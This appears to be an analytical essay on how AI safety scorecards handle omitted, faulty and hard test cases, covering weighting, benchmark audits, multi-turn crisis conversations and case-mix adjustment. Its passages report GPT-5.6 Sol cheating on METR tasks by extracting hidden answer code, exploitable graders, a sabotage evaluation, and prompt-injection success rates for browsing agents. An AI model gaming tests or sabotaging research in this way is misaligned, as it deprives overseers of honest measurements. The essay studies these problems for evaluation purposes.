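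### How the weights change the answer

So far every case has counted equally, but a scorecard's plan rarely matches how people use a product or how much harm a failure does. Changing the weights can reverse the order of A and B without any new tests. Suppose the omitted cases make up 20% of the publisher's plan but only 2% of real requests, and a failure in one of them is ten times as serious as a failure elsewhere.

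| How the cases count | Weight of omitted cases | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every planned case equally | 20% | 88.0 | 90.6 | B |
| Both groups of cases equally | 50% | 77.5 | 88.5 | B |
| By share of real use | 2% | 94.3 | 91.9 | A |
| By use and severity | 17% | 89.1 | 90.8 | B |

B leads whenever the omitted cases carry more than about 11% of the weight. This is the same 3/28 threshold as before, because coverage is a form of weighting. If the omitted cases made up 2% of real use, B would lead as long as failures in them were at least six times as serious as other failures.

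The choice of weights determines what the score measures. Weighting by use estimates how often an ordinary request goes wrong. Weighting by severity as well comes closer to the expected harm, but the result is no longer a percentage of requests handled safely, and experts may disagree about whether a failure with a suicidal user is ten times or a thousand times as serious as a rude reply. Counting the two groups equally avoids estimating use or severity, but the result then depends on how the publisher defined the groups. Splitting the omitted cases into "teenagers" and "people in crisis" would raise their combined weight from a half to two-thirds.

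Benchmarks have weights even if their designers never chose any. Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark score as an average over questions of different difficulty, so a test with many easy questions gives easy questions most of the weight. They used the results of models of varying ability to estimate the difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the questions in 25 benchmarks. In ten of the benchmarks, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be spread evenly.

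They use an even spread only as a default when nobody has stated a purpose. They accept an uneven mix if it matches the intended use, and suggest that a target mix could reflect the application. Their benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and medicine, so the count of ten is not direct evidence about safety tests.

Their theorem about rankings applies more widely. It calculates the most that a benchmark can distort one model's lead over another by multiplying the average distance between the benchmark's mix of difficulty and the mix the reader cares about by the rate at which the difference between the models changes as questions get harder. If the distance is 0.1 and the difference between the models changes by at most 30 points over the whole scale, the distortion is at most 3 points, so a model that leads by more than that would still lead on the reader's mix. This gives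 a narrower range than the worst-case bounds, but it requires knowing how the models compare on hard cases, which a publisher that has excluded those cases has to guess.

### Do rankings survive in practice?

Research on ordinary AI benchmarks gives mixed results on how often removing tasks changes the rankings, partly because the studies removed tasks in different ways.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, re-ranked about 55 language models using every possible set of four tests from SuperGLUE, which has eight tests of language understanding. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top threes. These models are old now, and many were variations on one design, so small changes in score could easily reorder them. Removing half the tests is also a more drastic exclusion than most publishers would make. But close scores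 are common at the top of a leaderboard, where readers look first.

The main counter-evidence comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which aimed to make testing cheaper. Ndzomga checked how well a subset of tasks from each of eight benchmarks could reproduce AI agents' full scores and rankings. He used some agents to choose the tasks and others to check the result, and tried five ways of dividing them. The subsets predicted rankings much better than scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. A measure of how well the subset predicted scores fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. On both measures, 1 is a perfect match. He advises benchmark operators who use a reduced set of tasks to report rankings, not raw scores.

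The first equation helps explain this. Scores change whenever the removed tasks are easier or harder than the rest, whereas rankings change only if the removal helps some agents much more than others. An exclusion is therefore easier to defend on a scorecard that reports ranks than on one that reports a score such as "95% safe".

Ndzomga's results also seem to support leaving out hard cases. He got the best rankings by keeping tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts had solved, with an average correlation of 0.91. Keeping the easiest tasks gave 0.89, and keeping only the hardest gave 0.64. He concludes that the hardest tasks mostly add noise.

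That conclusion doesn't carry over well to hard deployment settings. Ndzomga's hardest tasks were hard for almost every agent, and a task that everyone fails can't separate one agent from another. A hard deployment setting can still separate companies, as it does for A and B, where one handles 60% of the cases safely and the other 85%. Omitting that setting removes the largest difference between them. Ndzomga's own reasoning supports keeping cases with intermediate results like these.

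Even when the correlation is high, an important pair can be in the wrong order. In the worst of Ndzomga's five comparisons, again with the best selection method, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. A scorecard with nine companies has 36 pairs, so the same rate would put three or four pairs in the wrong order, and one of them could be the top two. His method begins with full runs of several agents to find which tasks are informative. He recommends occasional full runs afterwards to check that the ranking still holds, which a publisher can't do if it has never tested the omitted cases.

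### Ranking companies with missing results

Sometimes a publisher has results on a test for most but not all companies. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) list reasons for such gaps, including cost, private systems and incomplete data. They say that researchers usually discard the incomplete data or ignore some of the tests, and that either can bias the comparison.

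Their alternative uses rankings instead of scores. For each test, it takes every complete ranking that agrees with the known results and treats them all as equally likely. If X beat Y on a test that Z didn't take, Z could have come first, second or third, so X finishes ahead of Z in two of the three possible rankings and Y does in one. The method adds up these fractions over all the tests and ranks the systems by their totals, a procedure known as a Borda count.

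The method uses all the available results, and Himmi and colleagues report that it is more robust than existing approaches. But it gives an untested system the middle position on each test it missed. That is reasonable if the result is missing by accident, but it rewards the omission if Z was kept out because it was expected to come last. A simple average of the available scores instead rewards a company for skipping any test on which it would score below its own average.

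*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to take first place on a leaderboard. On MMLU, a set of 57 subject tests, the median was 16 subjects when the leaderboard used average scores and 44.5 when it used the *mean win rate*, the average share of rivals that a model matches or beats on each test. The calculation gives the model a perfect score on each test it trains on and leaves every rival's results unchanged. Excluding a test removes a result for every model, so these figures don't show how many tests a publisher would have to exclude to change the winner.

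Excluding a test with one extreme result will often change an average more than a win rate. A very high or low score can move an average a long way, while a win rate records only which model did better.

Win rates also depend on which companies are in the table, so excluding one company can change the order of the others. Suppose X, Y and Z take five tests. On three of them, X comes first, Y second and Z third. On the other two, Y comes first, Z second and X third. If each rival beaten on each test counts as a win, Y leads X by seven wins to six. If the publisher drops Z from the scorecard, X leads Y by three wins to two, although neither company's results have changed. Gordienko and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM project used average scores instead of win rates for a 2025 leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on what else is in the table.

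## When is a hard test case a broken one that should be removed?

The calculations above assumed that every omitted case was a fair test, but many test cases aren't. A task may leave out information that the solver needs, depend on software that isn't installed, or come with a grader that rejects correct answers. Every system then fails it, so its results look the same as those of an extremely difficult task. Leaving such a task out removes an error from the score, which is a publisher's best argument for excluding hard cases.

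Most of the evidence on faulty tasks comes from capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something, such as fix a bug. A model fails these tests by not doing the work, so broken tasks tend to look hard. But failing a safety test usually means doing something harmful, so a broken safety task may well look easy. For example, if an agent tries to send stolen data with a tool that doesn't work, a grader that looks only for the sent data will record a safe run.

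### Why no system solves a task

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on command-line tasks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production records of the benchmark's third version, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. It focuses on 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly.

The records included three kinds of control run. One ran the task author's own solution, which should pass, and another submitted an empty solution, which should fail. In the third, an agent was told to pass by any means available, which can expose an exploitable grader. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues combined these runs with logs and reviewers' comments, applied a series of checks in a fixed order, and gave each task the first label that fitted.

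| Label | Reason for the label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure failure | Technical breakdowns account for at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 |
| Passable only by cheating | Saved evidence shows a way past the grader without solving the task | 4 |
| Certified unsolved | Every recorded run of the author's solution passes | 78 |
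| Undecided | The records don't settle whether anyone could solve the task | 21 |

About a fifth of the 125 tasks had a known fault. A leaderboard shows 0% for every one of the faulty tasks. It also shows 0% for the tasks iron-codex, which no agent solved in 33 runs although its author's solution works, and pipeline-tied-weights, where all 18 runs broke down before the agent had done any real work.

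The 21 undecided tasks are difficult for a publisher to handle. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say "undecided" means there is too little evidence to classify a task, not that the task is halfway between hard and broken. A publisher could remove only the 26 tasks with a known fault, or all 47 without the "certified" label, including the undecided ones. If every agent takes every task, removing all 47 would raise each agent's score by about 8% of its value without changing the ranking.

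Even the 78 certified tasks may include faulty ones. For 53 of them, the records contain only one run of the author's solution. A more basic problem is that the author knows what the grader checks for. If the instructions omit a required file name, the author's solution will still use the right name and pass. The screen can therefore certify a task with missing information as unsolved, and Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge that the label doesn't prove a task is intrinsically hard.

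The records of 555 proposed tasks that never entered the benchmark suggest that missing information is a common problem. On average, agents passed ambiguous or underspecified tasks 17% of the time, broken or unstable tasks 18% of the time, and tasks that were too hard or had overly strict graders 10% of the time. Reviewers can't tell these problems apart from a low pass rate alone. Tasks with graders that agents could trick had an average pass rate of 41%, so a search confined to the hardest tasks would miss many of them. The categories are rough because an AI model assigned the reasons for rejection in a single pass through the reviewers' discussions.

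### Looking for faults in the task itself

Auditors can also look for missing information by comparing a task's instructions with its grading code. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI auditor, based on Claude Opus 4.7, that does this. It judges whether most of five hypothetical competent developers, given only the instructions, would produce something the grader accepts. It records a major fault if no amount of expertise could make up for the missing information, and a minor one if a competent developer could work it out with some effort. It does not flag a task that is clear but very difficult.

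The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major faults, at 42.2% of 3,900 tasks. About half of the problems in these benchmarks concerned grading, such as unreliable AI judges. One of the benchmarks, Agent Red Teaming, appears to be the test for which Alibaba has no result in the Future of Life Institute's index. The auditor found major faults in 12 of its 44 tasks and minor ones in another 16.

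The safety figures need more checking before a publisher acts on them. Human reviewers examined 56 of the auditor's major findings, fully agreeing with 73% of them and at least partly agreeing with 91%. But those findings came from twelve benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work, and none was a safety benchmark. Among the safety benchmarks, the share of audited tasks with major faults also ranged from 3% in one to 99% in another.

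Wang and colleagues then recalculated scores on five benchmarks that publish results for each task, using a version of the auditor that also reads records of agents' runs. The broader of two exclusion rules removed every task with a major or minor fault, and the narrower one removed only tasks with a major fault. Average scores rose on all five benchmarks under both rules, and rose more under the broader one. The largest increase was about 13 points, on a data-analysis benchmark called DABstep.

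The choice between the two rules also affected rankings. These are the results for two agents on Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the benchmark described above:

| Agent and model | All tasks | Without major faults | Without any faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% (2nd) | 84.9% (2nd) | 88.2% (5th) |
| Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% (7th) | 83.8% (5th) | 89.5% (2nd) |

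Droid overtakes ForgeCode only if the publisher also removes tasks with minor faults. Reasonable auditors are most likely to disagree about these faults, because a minor fault is by definition one that some competent people would overcome.

Removing tasks raises an average score only if agents did worse on those tasks than on the others. That could happen because faulty graders rejected good work, or because the auditor looked at the run records and flagged whatever the agents had failed. Wang and colleagues checked for the second possibility by comparing two versions of the auditor, one with access to run records and one without. On most of the benchmarks that both versions examined, the version with access found major faults in passed tasks at least about as often as the version without. This is decent evidence that the auditor wasn't simply flagging failed tasks, though it could still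 be somewhat too ready to excuse failures.

### Why auditing only failures raises scores

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems based on real bugs and feature requests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

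In 49 of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, although that name isn't in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining seven had other faults. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 were kept, so many faults can remain even after a careful review.

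The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems the audit covered. The 82 faulty problems it found make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

Auditing only the failures is a sensible way to find out why progress has stalled, but it's a poor basis for a corrected score. Removing a failure raises any score above 0%. Faults can also produce passes that a model didn't earn, and this kind of audit misses them. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a task that asked for the names of three researchers, although the grader checked only two.

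Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks. Ten of the tasks it passed and ten of the tasks it failed are faulty. Removing all 20 faulty tasks leaves 40 passes out of 80, so the score is still 50%. If the publisher audits only the failures, it removes ten tasks and the score rises to 50 out of 90, or 55.6%, solely because the ten faulty passes are still counted.

Auditing one model's failures can also favour that model over its rivals. Removing the 82 faulty problems would take away only problems that o3 had often failed, while a rival that had solved some of them would lose credit. OpenAI instead stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

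Models may not deserve all the credit they get for solving faulty tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it knew from published release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. A model can therefore pass a faulty task because it saw the answer during training. This strengthens the case for removing faulty tasks, and it means a publisher can't assume a task is sound just because some system has passed it.

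Auditors don't always agree on how many tasks to remove. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but according to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. Wang and colleagues' auditor, working without run records, found faults in 227 of the 731 tasks (31%) but rated only 85 of them as major. The totals are close, but OpenAI seems to have judged many more of the faults serious enough to spoil a result.

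Selective checking can affect safety tests too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage research without any prompting. Its AI judge flagged some sabotage, but staff reviewed those results by hand and concluded that the judge was wrong. Correcting false alarms is reasonable, but reviewing only the alarms can only reduce the amount of sabotage reported, and a judge that raises false alarms may also miss real cases. Checking a random sample of the runs that the judge marked as clean would help estimate how many it missed.

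### When a model cheats

A sound task can still produce a run that is hard to score. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

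Discarding the runs here leaves an interval so wide that the estimate is almost useless. METR explains that it leaves no data at all for several informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite are designed to take 16 hours or more.

The three estimates also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task as instructed. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Discarding the cheating runs is meant to measure what the model can do without cheating, but it assumes that the model would have done about as well on the discarded tasks as on similar ones. That is doubtful if a model is more likely to cheat when it's stuck.

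None of these choices is cautious in every context. Counting cheating as failure produces the lowest estimate of a model's abilities, which is strict when a developer wants to advertise those abilities but lenient when it needs to show that the model is below a dangerous level of capability. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

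If a publisher discards runs in which the model cheated as invalid, its safety scorecard loses important evidence that the model breaks rules. The publisher should report the rate of cheating separately, whatever it decides about the capability score. It should also describe the test conditions, because METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Refusals, timeouts and crashes

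A model's refusal can also count as either a test result or missing data. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, describes tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks.

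Claude's refusals are missing data if the benchmark is meant to measure hacking ability. They don't show what the model could do if an attacker got around its safeguards, and scoring them as zeros would make a capable model look incapable. But they are a good result if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model helps attackers. A scorecard that left Claude out because its benchmark was incomplete would lose some of the best evidence of its safety. A publisher should record the refusals as safe responses in the safety score and mark the capability score as unmeasured.

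A refusal isn't always safe, either. UK AISI treats a refusal to help with AI safety research as undesirable, and it found almost none from Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that stopped SaferAI's test. A chatbot that refuses to tell someone what to do after an overdose has also failed, even though its reply contains nothing harmful. For each test case, the publisher has to decide whether the model should help or refuse, and should do so before seeing any replies.

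Whether to count a timeout or crash depends on its cause. If the evaluator's own connection fails, the evaluator should try again and, if the problem continues, record the result as missing. If the product's filter blocks the reply or the model loops until time runs out, the run should count, because a real user could have the same experience. Whether the run counts as safe depends on the request, since an empty reply to someone in crisis might do harm.

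Often nobody knows why a run failed, but a publisher can still compare each company's failure rate. If 1% of one company's runs crash and 12% of another's crash on the same test, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the publisher shouldn't treat the missing runs as random. If the worst-case bounds on the scores allow more than one ranking, the publisher can't conclude from the test which company is safer.

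### Conditions for removing a case

A publisher can justify removing a test case if it can show that the case is faulty without relying on which systems failed it. For example, the grader might reject a correct answer or accept a harmful reply, or the task might lack a file it needs. A low pass rate is a good reason to inspect a case, but it isn't evidence of a fault. Auditors should also examine cases that systems passed, preferably without knowing the results. Wang and colleagues estimate that their AI auditor costs about $0.60 per task, so auditing needn't be expensive. A person should still confirm each fault before the publisher removes the case, because human reviewers didn't fully accept many of the auditor's findings.

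The publisher should write down its rule for removing cases before the results come in, and apply it to every system. If it removes a case for one company, it should remove that case for all of them, including any company that passed. The Future of Life Institute's benchmark averages appear to treat Google's and Mistral's BBQ results differently, which would not meet this condition. The rule should also cover how to score cheating, refusals and crashes.

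Finally, the publisher should report the score both with and without the removed cases. Readers of the Terminal-Bench 2 results could then see that Droid's second place depends on removing tasks with minor faults. Wang and colleagues warn that people could exclude flagged tasks selectively to inflate their scores, so they published the evidence for every finding and didn't issue a "cleaned" leaderboard. The publisher of a safety scorecard may need to keep some dangerous prompts secret, but it can still state how many cases it removed and why, and let an outside auditor inspect them. Undecided cases should stay in the main score, because otherwise a publisher could remove a case by failing to investigate it.

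Repairing a case is usually better than removing it. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes for 22 tasks. One required agents to fetch a video from YouTube, which was unreliable, so the maintainers included the video with the task. Repair matters most where a scorecard has few cases. If a faulty grader spoils the only ten cases about self-harm in Hindi, removing them leaves that setting untested. The fault is a reason to fix the grader and rerun the cases, not to exclude the setting.

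## Should hard deployment settings count towards the score?

After a publisher has repaired or removed its faulty test cases, some of those that remain are sound but difficult, such as a long conversation with a suicidal user. The publisher can test models on these cases but leave them out of the headline score. Leaving them out usually hurts readers more than it helps them, because models that perform almost identically on standard tests can behave very differently in hard settings. Most of the arguments for exclusion better support reporting the hard setting separately.

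### Long conversations

A *turn* is one message from the user and the model's reply. *TAF-MED* (2026) followed 4,000 three-turn medical conversations in which the user said they intended to treat themselves, and labelled the replies in the same way at each turn. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. An extra turn therefore doesn't always make replies less safe, but 71.6% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe reply.

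Testing only the first turn would also have given misleading results for some models. One model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%). But when its first reply was safe, it later gave an unsafe one 96.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 24.4% for Grok 4.3.

Developers find large gaps in their own tests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has two sets of results on suicide and self-harm. In one, the model answers a single risky message, and Anthropic counts the harmless replies. In the other, a second model plays a user over a whole conversation, following a specification written by Anthropic's policy experts, and the tested model has to respond appropriately throughout. These are the results through the API, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model):

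| Model | Single messages | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 61% (± 10) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) |

The two models that did best on single messages did worst in conversations. The margins of error for conversations are too wide to be sure of that order, but readers clearly couldn't tell from the single-message scores that all five models fall below 70% in conversations.

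Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counts a whole conversation as a failure if it contains one bad reply. A model whose replies are harmless 99.28% of the time would get through ten independent replies without a mistake only 93% of the time, and it would take about 51 replies for that rate to fall to 69%. The standard is also different, since a reply can be harmless and still be inappropriate. Opus 5's replies to people in distress, for example, were often too long and sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help.

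Safety scores depend on the product as well as the model. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 90% of the suicide and self-harm conversations. The system prompt raised its rate from 86% to 99% in conversations about child safety, but the rate stayed at 91% in those about election integrity. Testing only the API would therefore underrate claude.ai in some settings, and testing only claude.ai would overrate products that businesses build on the API without similar instructions.

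Hard settings can also reveal progress that standard tests miss. In an earlier post on user wellbeing, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the older Opus 4.1. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.1 scored 97.2%. In whole conversations, they scored 86% and 56%. Anthropic also had the models take over partway through real conversations that users had shared, some of which older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so the later 69% for Opus 5 doesn't mean it is worse than Opus 4.5.

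These figures all come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but outside researchers report the same pattern. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, and that those rates didn't reliably predict how the models behaved later in the conversation.

### People in crisis, teenagers and other languages

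A test on a sensitive subject can be easy. In single-message tests, Opus 5 scored higher on suicide and self-harm (99.28%) than it did overall across Anthropic's sixteen policy areas (96.34%). Developers have worked on obvious crisis messages for years, and a model can learn to answer them with a helpline number.

The difficulty seems to come from users who reveal their state of mind gradually or indirectly. *TherapyProbe* (2026) simulated six kinds of user talking to three mental health chatbots. All three passed benchmarks that used direct statements of crisis but failed when a user hinted at suicidal thoughts over several turns. The simulation searched for conversations that would go wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they do.

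Longer conversations sometimes help. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that models became more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide after the user had disclosed it several times. Even then, 14% of replies encouraged the user to keep chatting.

There is less evidence about teenagers. Most research on conversations about mental health crises has been on adults, according to *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on adolescent scenarios written by clinicians. Anthropic's child-safety results are mainly about people who try to exploit children, and don't measure how well Claude talks to a child. Anthropic can reply that claude.ai is only for adults. That is a reasonable argument for leaving teenagers out of a score for claude.ai, if the publisher prints "adults only" beside the score. It's a weaker argument for leaving them out of a score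 for the model, because other businesses can offer products built on Claude to minors if they add safeguards.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, included hard deployment settings in its assessment of Claude. It says that Claude, as an assistant for adults, has "meaningful safety strengths", and separately recommends that teenagers not use it for mental health advice or emotional support. A single score that averaged the two judgments would be no use to adults or teenagers.

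Even when a developer tests several languages, the published figures may not show a gap between them. Anthropic tests single messages in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but reports one pooled rate. Suppose each language had the same number of prompts, and the model was harmless 98.2% of the time in six languages and 85% in the seventh. The pooled rate would be 96.3%, almost exactly what Anthropic reports for Opus 5. Nothing suggests that Opus 5 has such a gap, but a reader couldn't detect one. All seven are also major languages, so a speaker of Khmer or Yoruba can learn very little from the result. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

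### Agents that read hostile web pages

Anthropic explains that web-browsing agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry an attacker's instructions.

The Opus 5 system card reports the share of attacks that succeeded in three settings: writing code, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and browsing. The models in this table used extended reasoning, and the first three columns show results without additional safeguards.

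| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing | Browsing, strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |

Comparing settings across a row is hard because Anthropic used different attackers in different settings and allowed 200 attempts per scenario for coding and computer use but only 10 for browsing. Comparing models within a column is fairer. Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, but in browsing, attackers succeeded against it eight times as often as against Opus 5. A scorecard without browsing would have shown the two models as roughly equal.

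The last column shows how a scorecard could make the opposite mistake. Anthropic ran the browsing test in Claude Cowork, which always runs with some safeguards, and the strongest safeguards removed nearly all the differences between models. The unprotected figures matter to a company that builds its own browsing agent and has to supply its own defences, but someone who uses Claude Cowork needs the protected figures.

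Even with safeguards, a model can be easier to attack in one deployment setting than in another. VentureBeat reported that the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, attackers got through within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Results also depend on whether the publisher counts attacks or scenarios. In the coding tests on Opus 5, 0.56% of attacks succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. The first figure is more useful to someone worried about a single random attack, and the second to someone facing an attacker who keeps trying.

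### Eye scans that the software rejected

The same problem arose earlier in medical AI. Google developed software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such software on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of the images were clear enough to assess ("gradable"), so the results didn't cover patients whose photographs weren't.

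For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's software in eleven Thai clinics. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the study, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or time off work.

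Google had a good reason for the rejections, since a guess from a blurred photograph could miss a disease that blinds people. But the rule also raised the accuracy figure while leaving some patients without a result. If software rejects 20% of images and is right about 95% of the others, only 76% of patients get a correct result that day. The 95% covers only clear photographs, so the 76% is the figure that describes the service.

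Counting the hard cases is more important for a chatbot than for the scan software. A patient whose scan the software rejects knows it and can go elsewhere, but a person in crisis may not realise that a chatbot has handled the conversation badly.

### When companies serve different users

The most serious argument for exclusion is fairness, because a company that takes on more hard cases can look worse than a competitor even if it handles every kind of case better. The proportion of easy and hard cases a company handles is its *case mix*. Suppose a publisher has records of 1,000 conversations from each of two companies, P and Q.

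| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations handled safely | 882 of 900 (98%) | 495 of 500 (99%) |
| Crisis conversations handled safely | 80 of 100 (80%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| All conversations handled safely | 96.2% | 92.0% |

Q has the better rate in both rows but trails by 4.2 points overall because half of its conversations are with people in crisis. Leaving out the crisis conversations puts Q ahead, 99% to 98%, without any statistical modelling. It also removes 95 of the 118 unsafe conversations.

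*Risk adjustment* keeps hard settings in the score by comparing each company's failures with the number expected for its mix of conversations. Across both companies, 23 of 1,400 ordinary conversations (1.6%) and 95 of 600 crisis conversations (15.8%) were unsafe. At those rates, P would have about 31 unsafe conversations and Q about 87. P had 38, which is 24% more than expected, and Q had 80, which is 8% fewer, so the adjusted score ranks Q first.

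But the expected rate comes from what companies already do. A company that served only people in crisis and failed 15.8% of them would get the same adjusted score as a company that served only ordinary users and failed 1.6%, because each would match the expected rate for its users. If the whole industry treats people in crisis badly, risk adjustment makes that the standard, and no company loses marks for it.

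Medicare, the US federal health insurer for older people, has faced this problem in its programme that cuts payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted within 30 days more often than expected. Medicare adjusted the expected rate for patients' age and illnesses but not for poverty. Hospitals with many poor patients objected that they were being penalised for circumstances outside their control, such as bad housing. Others feared that adjusting for poverty would excuse hospitals that gave poor people worse care.

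Congress required a compromise, and since October 2018 Medicare has sorted hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It compares each hospital with the median of its group. Suppose a hospital has 5% more readmissions than expected and the median hospital in its group has 4% more. Medicare used to base the penalty on the full 5 points but now bases it on 1 point, before a final correction that keeps its total savings about the same.

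The change lowered penalties at the hospitals with the most low-income patients and raised them at those with the fewest. But the new comparison didn't change any hospital's readmission rate, and a hospital can now avoid a penalty for a poor result if similar hospitals do just as badly. A scorecard that compared companion apps only with each other would have the same weakness, because the best app could earn a high grade while failing more users than any general chatbot.

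Hospitals also have a better claim to such allowances than AI companies do. A hospital can't easily choose who lives nearby, and people would suffer if it closed. An AI company decides whether to launch a companion app, who can open an account and how long a conversation can last. Its case mix is partly a business decision, so it might be reasonable to hold the company responsible for it in a safety score.

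The fairness argument is even weaker for scores from a fixed test, because every model is tested on the same cases, such as the same 500 crisis conversations. It applies mainly to scores based on real use, complaints or incidents.

A fixed test can be unfair in other ways. Anthropic compared models on 1,130 prompt injection attacks that had worked well in a public competition. It warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable, because Gemini was one of the models the participants had attacked. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other developers' models may have had some. The remedy in both cases is to improve the test or flag the result, since every model faces the same setting, an agent under attack.

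### When there are too few cases

P's 80% is based on only 100 crisis conversations. P and Q differ by 5 points in that setting, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so we can't conclude from the records that Q is safer for people in crisis. Including those conversations in a grade would add noise as well as information.

For a publisher that writes its own tests, the number of cases depends mostly on budget. It needs about 385 conversations to estimate an 80% rate to within 4 percentage points. Very rare failures take more, because a model that gets through 300 conversations without one could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

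Some settings are hard to sample however much a publisher spends. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that collecting conversations that run for months and include a crisis could put vulnerable people at risk. The paper instead simulated such conversations, using the real chat histories of 22 consenting users and inserting an invented crisis halfway through. Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who confides in a chatbot, but the simulations give a publisher more information than leaving the row empty.

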